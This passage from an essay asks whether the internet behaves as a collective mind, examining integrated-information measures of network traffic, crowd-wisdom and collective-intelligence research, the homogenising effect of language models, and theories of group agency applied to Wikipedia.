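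The two nodes that copy each other have a phi of 2 bits if we try every starting state, but −1 bit if we watch a single run that starts with A on and B off. In that run the nodes swap states at every step, so only two combinations ever occur, and the whole's past gives 1 bit about its present. Each node also changes at every step, so its own past predicts its present perfectly, which gives 1 bit per node. Subtracting these from the whole's 1 bit gives Φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

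Some measures of integrated information, or phi, can be negative. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, suggest reading a negative value as a sign that the parts of a network carry overlapping information. They also compared six measures of phi on simulated networks of eight nodes, and no two agreed consistently. To interpret a report that a network's phi has risen, we therefore need to know which measure was used.

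### Twelve minutes of traffic

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, applied the regression version of phi to internet traffic, after finding that phi correlated with better performance in small work groups and among Wikipedia editors. Their data came from CAIDA, the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis, which recorded traffic on a commercial backbone, one of the high-capacity lines that carry data between cities. CAIDA supplied one hour of traffic for each month, and Engel and Malone chose 12 of these hours, about six months apart, from August 2008 to March 2014, all recorded by a monitor in San Jose, California. They analysed only the fourth minute of each hour, 12 minutes in total, to avoid programs that start automatically on the hour.

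The records give the time, sender and destination of every packet, with the addresses consistently disguised. Between about 200,000 and 1.6 million machines sent packets in the months Engel and Malone studied. They knew of no way to compute phi for anywhere near that many, so they drew samples of 100 machines. In their main method, they started at a random machine, moved to one it had sent packets to, and continued from there, with a 15 per cent chance at each step of returning to the first machine. They drew 100 samples for each date and averaged the results.

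They then divided the minute into 600 steps of 100 milliseconds. They counted a machine as on during a step if it sent a packet and off if it did not. They chose 100 milliseconds because it gave the highest average phi across all the dates. It is also about the time a packet typically takes to cross the internet in one direction, which suggests that the measure reflected real exchanges between machines.

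Phi rose over the six years with a slope of 1.779, though a table in the same paper gives 1.675. The p-value was below 0.0001, so chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a trend. The growth of the internet does not explain the rise by itself, because the samples started with the same number of machines each time. Two other methods that followed packets from machine to machine gave nearly the same slope. The slope was smaller but still significant with larger samples, at 0.45 for 150 machines and 0.65 for 200.

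When Engel and Malone picked the 100 machines at random, the slope was −0.26 and not significant. They had expected this method to detect little, since 100 machines drawn from several hundred thousand will seldom be in contact with one another. That expectation is reasonable, but it limits the finding, because the rise occurred among machines selected for having exchanged packets, which most pairs of machines on the line had not done.

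### How much of the rise to believe

The on/off records show only whether a machine sent any packets in a given step, not how many it sent or what they contained. An automatic backup and a conversation between two scientists could therefore produce the same pattern.

The records also cover very little of the internet. According to CAIDA's *Passive Monitor* page, the line belonged to one provider, which divided its traffic between San Jose and Los Angeles among several parallel lines. The monitor was attached to only one of them. CAIDA says its monthly recordings on lines of this type usually ran from 13:00 to 14:00 Universal Time, which is early morning in California. A trend on this line might also hold elsewhere, but we can't infer that from twelve minutes of early-morning traffic.

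A bigger problem is that phi dropped noticeably between September 2011 and March 2012. Engel and Malone attribute the drop to a hardware upgrade at the recording site. They corrected for it by adding a permanent step to their model, which in effect raised all the later values by the same amount. But according to CAIDA's *Data Usage Frequently Asked Questions*, the number of parallel lines between the two cities rose from four to six towards the end of 2011. The traffic spread out, so the one line that CAIDA was monitoring carried less, but that line's traffic slowly returned to its 2011 level by the end of 2012. If phi recovered along with the traffic, the permanent step would have made the model count some of that recovery as growth.

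The dip also makes it less clear what phi was measuring. Measured phi fell when two lines were added between San Jose and Los Angeles, apparently because one line had become less busy. The extra lines did not make the internet less integrated, and if anything they tied the two cities more closely together. To test whether changes in traffic volume could explain their results, Engel and Malone repeated the analysis using only the first ten million packets of each minute. Date still predicted phi, this time even for machines picked blindly. But in busy months ten million packets take less than a minute to pass, which leaves fewer steps to analyse. A regression that uses 100 machines to predict each machine finds more chance patterns when it has fewer steps. The check therefore removed traffic volume as a possible cause of a false trend, but the reduced number of steps may have created one.

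In 67 per cent of cases, the calculation first gave no value or an impossible one (below zero or above the number of machines). Engel and Malone then removed the 5 per cent of machines whose activity varied least and tried again, on average about twice. They argue that such machines contribute hardly anything to phi, which is true of each machine taken singly. But the samples no longer all contained 100 machines, and the early samples would have shrunk more if such machines were more common in the early years. Treating negative values as errors is also a drawback, because a negative value can correctly indicate overlapping information. *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* (2016) describes the negative values as a defect, but still accepts Barrett and Seth's argument that this version of phi measures how informative a system is about itself relative to its parts.

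The most serious weakness in Engel and Malone's method is how they divided the system. Since they could not search for the weakest link among 100 machines, they treated every machine as a separate part. For Balduzzi and Tononi's two separate pairs, this shortcut gives 4 bits where the correct answer is zero. For 50 separate pairs of machines, each copying its partner, it gives 100 bits, the highest value that 100 on/off machines can reach, although no pair affects any other. Much internet traffic is between two machines, such as a laptop and a server. Engel and Malone checked the shortcut on Wikipedia articles with up to 14 editors, where it correlated at 0.83 with the full search. But people who edit the same article all respond to the same text, so they are much less likely than strangers' laptops to fall into unrelated pairs.

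Their result could therefore mean that the machines on the line were becoming one system, or that a growing number of separate conversations were becoming more active. We can only tell which by looking at how the conversations connect.

### Paths, borders and platforms

The links of the web are the easiest connections to map. In 2000, Andrei Broder and colleagues published a map of about 200 million pages and 1.5 billion links. They found a core of about 56 million pages in which a reader could get from any page to any other by clicking. A second group of pages led into the core but could not be reached from it, and a third could be reached from the core but did not lead back. Other pages were attached to these groups or had no connection to them. For two pages picked at random, a path of links led from the first to the second only about a quarter of the time.

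Robert Meusel and colleagues later mapped 3.5 billion pages collected in 2012. About half belonged to the core, so the web seems to have become better connected. The comparison is rough because the programs that collect pages find them by following links, so the shape of the map depends partly on where the programs start and how long they run. Neither map includes much of what people write in private groups or behind a login.

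Links send nothing by themselves, so a path of links only makes it possible for one part of the web to influence another. The maps can show that some parts have no route to others, but not that connected parts influence each other. Engel and Malone's records are more informative in that respect because they at least show machines sending something.

National shutdowns come closer to an experiment, because they remove connections and show what stops working. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut nearly the whole country off from the internet for about five days. Egyptians lost a great deal, but people elsewhere could still use most of the network as before. In November 2019, Iran cut most of its connections to the outside world for about a week, and many domestic services, including banking, kept running without them.

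Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Balduzzi and Tononi say that this splits experience in two, so that the patient experiences the right half of the visual field independently of the left. The two halves of a divided internet also lose contact, but there is no sign that they had been doing anything together that neither could do alone, apart from exchanging messages and goods. A defender could fairly answer that brains also survive the loss of a part, and that a few days without Egypt is a small loss. So shutdowns are evidence against tight integration but don't rule out a looser kind.

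Companies divide the network too. A message in a WhatsApp group does not appear on WeChat, and a search engine cannot read it. Data from the two platforms may travel through the same cables and routers, but no program combines it. The boundary between two such platforms would be a good place to look for the point where the internet is least integrated.

People constantly carry information from one platform to another, for example by posting a screenshot of a joke they saw elsewhere. A system that includes the users is therefore better integrated than the machinery alone, which favours Heylighen's version of the global brain over a mind made only of computers. But this integration is slow, and it depends on what each person happens to notice and chooses to pass on. Most of what is on one platform never reaches the others.

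### Failing together

When a large part of the internet fails at once, it can seem like a single organism. Two failures in late 2025 gave this impression, and the company responsible for each published an account of what went wrong.

On 20 October 2025, many apps and websites stopped working because of a fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. Amazon said that two automated processes that maintained the address record of a database service had interfered with each other and left the record empty. Programs could no longer find the database, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed. On 18 November, Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage too. It said that a change to the permissions on one of its databases had doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file went out to machines across its network,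 where it exceeded a size limit and made the software fail.

These failures show that a great many websites depend on a few suppliers, but not that the websites depend on one another. Similarly, when the power fails in a block of flats, all the lamps go out together, even though they aren't parts of one system in the sense that phi is meant to measure.

Suppose two online shops use the same supplier and are up or down exactly when it is. The supplier is up half the time, and its state seldom changes from one step to the next. The past of the two shops together gives nearly 1 bit about their present, because they always match and so have only two joint states. The past of each shop alone also gives nearly 1 bit about its own present. Phi subtracts the two separate amounts from the joint one, so it is close to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated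 Information Decomposition* (2021) explains that redundancy, the information that the parts share, lowers this version of phi.

Balduzzi and Tononi reach a similar result without negative numbers. They take three nodes that form an integrated system and attach three more that only copy them. The original three keep their phi of 3 bits, but the phi of all six is zero because the copies add nothing beyond what the originals already determine. Websites that go down with their supplier are like the copies.

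Amazon's account contains some evidence of integration on a smaller scale. After the database came back, a backlog in the system that manages its rented computers delayed the recovery and caused further trouble for services that needed those computers. The parts affected one another over several hours, but they were all services of one company, mostly in one region, and that company's engineers ended the problem. This is better evidence that the network contains some tightly integrated systems than that the whole network is one.

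### What a rise in phi can show

Shared failures lower phi, but a shared cause can also raise it. Suppose two machines, A and B, both react to signals from a third machine outside the sample. The third machine sends a signal or stays silent at random. A reacts at once, and B, which is further away, reacts one step later. A's past then predicts B's present perfectly, while neither machine's past predicts its own present. Phi is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, although A and B have no influence on each other. Engel and Malone's samples included only 100 of the machines on the line, so they must have left out many common causes of this kind.

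Even where the influence is real, it may be very simple. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) compares small systems that each have a phi of 1 bit. In one, the first node just delivers its state to the second and gets nothing back. Another has to combine information, because the first node's next state depends on both nodes together and knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it. Since the internet exists to deliver messages, we should expect it to have a positive phi even if the sceptics are right that it is only a medium. A postal service would also have a positive phi if we recorded who posted letters each day and people answered promptly.

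Better records of the same kind would not remove the difficulty. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) compares two networks of three nodes, in which each node copies its input correctly 75 per cent of the time. In one, the nodes form a ring. In the other, two nodes copy each other and the third copies itself. If all three nodes are on, both networks have the same chance of moving to any particular next state. Yet the ring has a phi of about 0.49 and the other network a phi of zero. (These values are not comparable with the 2 bits of the first example, because Tanabe uses a newer version of phi, which gives zero for copying without errors.) An observer who saw the networks only in that state could never tell them apart. The observer would have to start them in other states, or cut a connection and see what changed.

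Researchers could do this on a small scale, for example by silencing one of their own servers at random moments and measuring whether machines several steps away behaved differently. A large effect on distant machines, through many intermediate ones, would be much better evidence of integration than the traffic records. It would still not give us the phi of the whole internet, and we can't extrapolate from 100 machines to billions. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2019), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, point out that we do not yet know in general whether larger systems are easier or harder to integrate than small ones. They calculated a modified phi for networks of infinite size, but only by assuming that all the units within a region are connected in the same way. In those networks, phi grows without limit near certain critical points, where a small change can affect the whole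 system. Nobody has shown that the internet is near such a point, and its machines vary widely.

Engel and Malone claim only that the internet has shown an increase in one kind of complex interaction. They leave open whether phi has anything to do with consciousness, as integrated information theory holds. Even their claim about the internet is broader than their data, which come from one line. If the rise is real, the activity of machines already exchanging packets on that line became a better predictor of what other machines in the same sample would do a tenth of a second later. This could mean that the machines were merging into a larger system, but it could also mean that more pairs of programs had begun to answer each other automatically.

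## Whether the whole thinks better than its parts

Even if the internet has become more integrated, it may not have become better at solving problems. Motorists in a traffic jam depend heavily on one another, but this doesn't help any of them arrive sooner. We therefore have to judge whether the network thinks collectively by how well it solves problems.

### Why many guesses can beat one

In 1907, the British scientist Francis Galton analysed guesses of an ox's weight from a contest at a country fair. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, there were 784 guesses, and their median (the middle guess in order of size) was within 1 per cent of the true weight.

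Suppose four people guess the length of a bridge that is 100 metres long, and their guesses are 70, 90, 110 and 150. The average is 105, which is closer than any of the four, because the high guesses largely cancel the low ones. We can make this exact by squaring the errors. The average is off by 5, so the collective error is 25. The four people are off by 30, 10, 10 and 50, and the average of those squares is 900. The diversity of the group, meaning the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, is 875. These quantities always fit together in the same way:

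collective error = average individual error − diversity

25 = 900 − 875

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Since diversity is never negative, the collective error can't exceed the average individual error. But the crowd can still do worse than its best member. If the guesses had been 100, 120, 130 and 150, the first person's guess would have been better than the crowd's average, but we would have had to know whom to ask.

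Galton, not the people at the fair, combined the guesses, so the contest shows that a crowd can contain a good answer that no one in it knows. A school of fish comes closer to thinking collectively. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective* describes how each fish heads for its own rough estimate of a target's location while trying to stay with the others. The school then moves in the average direction, which is usually better than the direction a single fish would choose. A planetary mind would likewise need the network itself to combine what its members know.

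### When the errors are shared

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If all four people had seen a misleading sign that added 40 metres to their guesses, they would have said 110, 130, 150 and 190. Their diversity would still be 875, but their average would rise by 40 metres to 145.

Errors can also be partly shared. Suppose each person's guess has a typical error of 20 metres, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The typical error of the average of n guesses is then:

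20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| People | No correlation | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 20 m |
| 100 | 2 m | 10.1 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 m | 10 m |

A million people give a far better answer than a hundred if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of only 0.25, the extra 999,900 people improve the answer by about 15 centimetres. So if most people online get their information from the same sources, having billions of them gives the network little advantage over a much smaller group.

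### Is there a general group ability?

Most thinking does not produce a number that we can average. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked at a wider range of tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups and called the group's general ability c.

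In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements, and then played draughts against a computer. The researchers used factor analysis to find the weighted average of the task scores that captured as much as possible of the variation between groups. This first factor, c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, and the next factor for 18 per cent. A group's c correlated at 0.52 with its success at draughts, while the average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

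In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44 per cent of the variance in the groups' scores across tasks. The groups ended with an architectural design task, which 63 other people did alone. Among those working alone, more intelligent people did better, with a correlation of 0.33, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict its score.

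Groups had a higher c if their members were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and a lower c if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also had a higher c, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The first study's c combined scores on five tasks, and the average correlation between them was 0.28. If every pair had correlated at exactly 0.28, the first factor would have accounted for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42 per cent, of the variation. With no correlation at all, it would still have accounted for 20 per cent. The share also varied widely between tasks. A group's c correlated at 0.86 with its score on the visual puzzles but at 0.38 with its score on brainstorming. Squared, these correlations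 mean that c accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in puzzle scores and 14 per cent in brainstorming scores.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, raised a similar objection after re-examining six samples. They found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, and suspected that low effort by some groups had inflated even that. Suppose five of 40 groups hardly try. They list few uses for a brick and type few lines of text, so the two scores will correlate across all 40 groups even if they are unrelated among the other 35. Credé thinks no single factor can capture how a team works, and in the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), he points to leadership, communication and decision-making skills as separate influences. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective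 Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support the low-effort explanation, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

Two meta-analyses published in 2021 reached different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its collective intelligence, followed by its members' skills and then its composition.

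Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) were more cautious in *g versus c*. Across 857 groups, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, and so accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. Members' average IQ correlated at 0.06, but only 366 of the groups had the data for that comparison, and earlier meta-analyses had put that correlation at 0.28. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

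Rowe and colleagues also found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. *High-performing teams* reports that in some of the independent studies, by Bates and Gupta, members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. The meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues has a larger sample, but it does not settle the matter, because Woolley and Thomas Malone, another author of the 2010 paper, helped to write it. Settling it would require researchers who did not propose the factor to find it reliably.

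Its supporters have since refined their account. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning fits better than the alternatives they considered, especially in established groups. Their data cover 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies, the same totals as in 2021, so they appear to have reanalyzed the same evidence.

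Even if c is real, it compares groups with each other, not with their own members. A team could have a higher c than its rivals and still do worse than its cleverest member working alone. The result about talking time is more relevant to collective thinking because it concerns how the members are connected. But the groups chose for themselves who spoke. To show that sharing talking time evenly makes a group more capable, researchers would have to assign some groups to share it and others not to.

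### Phi in teams and on Wikipedia

Engel and Malone tested whether groups perform better when they are more integrated, using phi, the measure they also applied to internet traffic. They used data from 68 four-person groups in an earlier experiment. Some groups had talked face to face, and the others had used text chat. For the face-to-face groups, they recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second and measured how well this predicted who would be speaking two seconds later. For the chat groups, they treated each line of text as one time step.

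Phi correlated with c at 0.370. The correlation fell to 0.290 but remained significant when Engel and Malone left out one group with unusually low scores. These groups were small enough that they could search every possible division for the weakest one, so they avoided the shortcut that makes the internet result so hard to interpret.

The correlation may still have a simpler explanation. If one person talks all the time and the others stay silent, phi will be low because nobody's activity changes. Phi may therefore partly measure how evenly people share the conversation, which Woolley and colleagues had already linked to c. Engel and Malone accept that simpler measures might predict performance just as well. Motivation might also lead groups to talk more responsively and to score better, in which case integration would not be the cause of their success.

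Engel and Malone also examined 999 important Wikipedia articles and calculated phi from the order in which editors made their changes. In the 60 days before an article reached its current quality rating, phi was highest for the top two ratings, lower for the middle two, and lower still for the lowest. The differences held after they allowed for the number of editors and how often each one edited.

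This is the best evidence so far that integration and quality go together in a large online project. But Wikipedia's procedures may explain some of the link. When editors nominate an article for the highest rating, reviewers ask for changes and other editors make them, so trying to win a better rating could produce the exchanges that raise phi. The result also concerns people working on one text, under shared rules, with a clear idea of what a good article looks like, whereas most people online have no such common task.

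### What happens when people see one another's answers

Connections between people can also spread mistakes. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accurate ones. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's individual estimates on others, and nothing on the rest.

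Whether the crowd did better than its members depended on how the researchers averaged the guesses. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 2,644, because a few people had guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which multiplies n guesses together and takes the nth root, was 132, because it gives very high guesses less weight. Across all the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases. On a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to the geometric mean, the average was closer in 77.1 per cent of cases.

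When students could see other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the collective error hardly changed. Lorenz and colleagues describe this as undermining the wisdom of the crowd. But by the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. Individual students had therefore learned from one another, even though the group as a whole had not. In the bridge example, if everyone moves halfway towards the average of 105, diversity falls from 875 to about 219 and the average individual error from 900 to about 244.

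Anyone relying on the group for advice would have been worse off. As the students' estimates moved closer together, the truth tended to lie nearer the edge of their range, or outside it. The students also became more confident, although their collective answer was no better. An outsider might easily have mistaken close agreement among a dozen people for a dozen independent confirmations.

Other experiments have found that feedback helps. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people estimated more accurately after seeing statistics or arguments from the rest of their group, and calls the Zurich result surprising. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They concluded that the outcome depends both on how the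 first guesses are distributed and on how much influence is concentrated in a few people. This is plausible, since an influential person who is nearly right will improve a badly mistaken group but may make an accurate one worse. So we can't say whether a more connected internet improves or worsens people's joint judgement without knowing what they believed at the start and whom they listen to.

Online ratings provide a test at a larger scale. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They gave a random selection of the comments an artificial vote up or down. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a comment with an added positive vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote for it too, and such comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average.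 Because the researchers assigned the extra votes at random, differences in the comments' quality can't explain the higher ratings.

The artificial negative votes had no lasting effect. Some users followed them, but others voted the comment back up, and these reactions cancelled out. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explains that the added votes did not seem to attract a different type of voter, and that at least part of their effect came from people changing their opinions. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

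These users corrected unfair criticism but not unearned praise, so the site only partly repaired its own mistakes. This is a problem for Heylighen's account of the web as a system that learns from traces, because a vote influences the next reader whether or not it was deserved, and later votes then make an accident look like a considered judgement. Wikipedia's editors can at least explain why they undid one another's work, while a rating shows only the vote total.

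### Language models as a shared source

People increasingly take answers and wording from language models, which could help them individually while making their mistakes more alike. Suppose our four guessers all consult the same model about the bridge, get an answer of 112 metres, and after small adjustments guess 110, 112, 112 and 114. The average individual error falls from 900 to 146, but the diversity falls from 875 to 2, so the collective error rises from 25 to 144. Individuals are now typically off by about 12 metres instead of 30, but the crowd is also off by 12 instead of 5.

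Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar trade-off in writing. In an experiment published in 2024, they let some writers of very short stories take ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these stories as more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers. But the stories were also more alike than those people wrote unaided. This shows that each writer can gain while the range of ideas available to everybody shrinks. It does not show that the group became less accurate, because a short story has no correct answer.

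Using models from different companies may not restore the variety. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported the same year that models also resemble one another on open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Newer models may make fewer mistakes but could still share the ones they make.

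Models also affect what people post for others to find. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it or less use for it. If the gardener with the yellowing tomatoes had asked a chatbot, she might have got the same advice about Epsom salts more quickly, but she would not have left a public thread where the next gardener could find the answer and a stranger could correct it.

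A defender of the global brain can reply that a language model combines what millions of people have written and gives the result to anyone who asks. This helps people who would otherwise have found nothing. Whether it also makes the whole more intelligent depends on how much independent knowledge people keep adding, and experiments on single tasks are too short to measure that.

### What measuring the whole would take

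Groups can outperform their members when they have a good way to combine contributions, such as a suitable average or Wikipedia's editing rules. But nobody has measured how well the internet performs as a whole. Engel and Malone acknowledge that they have no clear performance measure for it, so we can't tell from the rise they found in phi whether the network has become better at solving problems.

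To measure whether the network thinks better than its parts, we would first need a rule for deciding what its answer is. On how to treat a burn, for example, the internet contains good advice, bad advice and advertisements. We could take the top search result, the answer with the most votes or the reply of a popular chatbot, but we would have to choose before we knew which was right. Otherwise we could always find a correct page somewhere and credit it to the network, just as Lorenz and colleagues could have made their crowd look foolish or wise by choosing a different kind of average.

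The problems would also have to be new. If somebody had already published the solution, the test would measure how well the web stores and finds information. Forecasts, such as next year's wheat harvest in each of several hundred districts, would be suitable because nobody could look up the answers in advance but anyone could check them later. A fair test would also include other kinds of problem, since a network that forecasts well might be poor at design.

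For comparison, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to work alone, to work alone and have their answers combined at the end, or to exchange information freely online. If the connected volunteers did no better than the combined answers of the separate ones, the connections would have added nothing. Each arrangement would also need the same number of people and the same amount of time and computing power. Otherwise, one might do better only because it had more resources.

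Such an experiment would still test a group of volunteers, not several billion users. The method of Woolley and colleagues can't be applied to the whole internet either, because c describes differences between groups, and there is only one internet. We could compare the same network in different years, but its users, computers and stored knowledge would all have changed along with its connections. A large platform could get closer by randomly varying whether millions of its users see one another's answers and checking which arrangement solves more problems. It would still measure only the part of the network it controls.

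## Whether the whole models itself and pursues goals

A pocket calculator solves problems without wanting anything, so a network that outperformed all its members might still have no goals of its own. Philosophers have worked out what it takes for a committee, company or state to have views and goals of its own, and we can ask whether the internet meets the same conditions.

### What makes a group an agent

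In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents, in addition to the people who compose them. They define an agent as something that represents how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and acts on both together. A group can do this without any force beyond what its members do. List writes on his website that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, even though social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and aims to groups. A group's agency would therefore be weakly emergent.

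An agent also has to pursue its aims in varied circumstances. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) contrasts a sunflower, which only turns to follow the sun, with a robot that can stand up any bottle or cup that has fallen over on a table. He then describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a cliff, because unlike a company or a church, they have no way of making plans as a group.

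Pettit adds that the members must knowingly go along with the parts the group gives them, though not necessarily freely, since someone may take a job only because the alternative is starvation. They also need a shared voice that settles what the group thinks and wants. The simplest is a spokesperson, an idea Pettit takes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Whatever the spokesperson says for the group becomes the group's view, because the members have accepted that they will act on it.

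### Why a vote is not enough

Most groups would rather vote than obey one person, but voting can leave a group without a coherent view. Suppose three engineers agree to retire an old internet protocol if it is insecure and its replacement is ready, and otherwise to keep it.

| | Is the old protocol insecure? | Is the replacement ready? | Should we retire the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
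| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each engineer's are consistent, a problem List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. If the committee acted on every majority vote, it would warn the public that the old protocol was insecure and announce that the replacement was ready, but refuse to switch.

The committee could vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. It would then retire the protocol, although two of its three members are against that. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and keep the protocol, but it would have no agreed reason to give a hospital that asked why. It could also hold a trial vote, notice the conflict and discuss which answer to change. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual answers, give all members equal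 weight, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and still always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group that wants coherent views therefore needs a procedure that will sometimes overrule the majority of its members. This is a good reason to say that the views belong to the group. But such a procedure also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. If Ben knows that the committee decides by the premises, he can get his way by denying that the old protocol is insecure. The committee will then keep the protocol and officially regard it as secure, although two of its three members think it is insecure. We could predict this committee's next decision better by studying Ben than by studying its official views.

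### Who decides for the internet

The internet as a whole has no procedure for turning its users' opinions into a view of its own. A search engine puts one answer above the others, but a rival may rank them differently, and nobody else has to act on either ranking.

Some bodies that help to run the internet have procedures for forming a group view. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of its protocols, discusses a proposal in a working group until the chairs judge that there is "rough consensus". The published standard then states the group's view, but the task force can't make anyone follow the standard. It published a specification for a new address system, IPv6, in 1998, and many networks still depend on the older IPv4.

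Wikipedia went further on 18 January 2012, when its English-language edition closed for a day to protest two anti-piracy bills in the US Congress. More than 1,800 editors had discussed what to do, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, carried out their decision. In this, Wikipedia acted much as a group agent would. Several other websites joined the protest, while Twitter stayed open. This wider protest was more like the human chain on the beach, because the websites had no standing procedure for deciding together how to respond to the next bill.

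### Conflict among Wikipedia's editors

A group might also have beliefs and values without ever holding a vote. DeDeo (2014), in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia*, makes this case from 979,426 edits to 62 heavily edited pages. He separated reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work, from all other edits, and treated reverts as a sign of conflict. He then measured how the chance of a new revert changed as editors went on without one. On average, it fell roughly with the square root of the number of edits:

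chance of a revert = p / √(k + 1)

Here k is the number of edits since the last revert, and p is the chance that another revert immediately follows it. If p is 30 per cent (an invented figure), the chance falls to 15 per cent after three edits without a revert and 10 per cent after eight.

DeDeo first tried to explain this with a model of individual editors. Each editor weighs the benefit of reverting against the benefit of cooperating and the risk that the next person will revert her. She knows what the last editor did but not who will come next, and editors differ in how much they value the norm against reverting. In this model, the chance of a revert stays the same however many peaceful edits came before, which contradicts the data. To fit the data, DeDeo had to assume that the editors' respect for the norm, and their expectations of one another, grow with every peaceful edit.

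DeDeo doubts that individual editors' minds change in this way. More than half of them were active on a page for less than a day, which gave them little time to study one another. Most runs of two or more peaceful edits also involved at least three people. He concludes that the growing trust belongs to the group, and that psychological laws about the group explain the pattern. He accepts that an editor-by-editor explanation is possible in principle, but thinks it would replace one simple law with an enormous number of finely adjusted processes.

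Recent editing of a page seemed to matter more for reverts than recent discussion of it. Among editors who had changed the page within its last ten edits, the chance of a revert fell faster, roughly in proportion to 1/k. Recent use of the page's discussion section made little difference. This gives some support to Heylighen's claim that Wikipedia's editors coordinate through the text itself. But reverts measure only one kind of conflict, and discussion may still improve the articles.

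A simpler explanation could account for much of the pattern. Suppose half of the runs begin in quarrelsome periods, when every edit has a 50 per cent chance of being a revert, and half begin in calm periods, when the chance is 10 per cent. The chance of another revert is then 30 per cent straight after a revert, about 16 per cent after three peaceful edits and about 10 per cent after eight, because a run of peaceful edits is much more likely in a calm period. These figures are close to those from DeDeo's formula, even though nobody's beliefs or values have changed during the run. Two kinds of period would not reproduce the formula for very long runs, but a mixture of more kinds might.

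DeDeo (2016) later studied the same kind of page in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, using a hidden Markov model, which treats a page as always being in one of several states that we can't observe directly. Each state has its own chance of producing a revert and its own chances of leading to the other states. Pages tended to stay in a more peaceful or a more quarrelsome mode for weeks, and sometimes for months or years. The page on George W. Bush switched between modes 16 times. DeDeo found no sign that particularly antisocial editors set off the switches, and only weak links between the switches and administrators' restrictions or major news.

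This is better evidence for something at the group level, because a mode can outlast most of the editors who were there when it began. But a rainy season also outlasts every cloud in it and helps us predict tomorrow's weather, and we don't call it a belief. To show that a quarrelsome mode is a belief or a value, DeDeo would have to show what it is about and how the group acts on it in different circumstances. His standard for a group mind is lower than List and Pettit's because he doesn't require the members to cooperate closely. He also says editors interact too rarely for the group to have experiences.

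### Does an aim of the whole predict anything?

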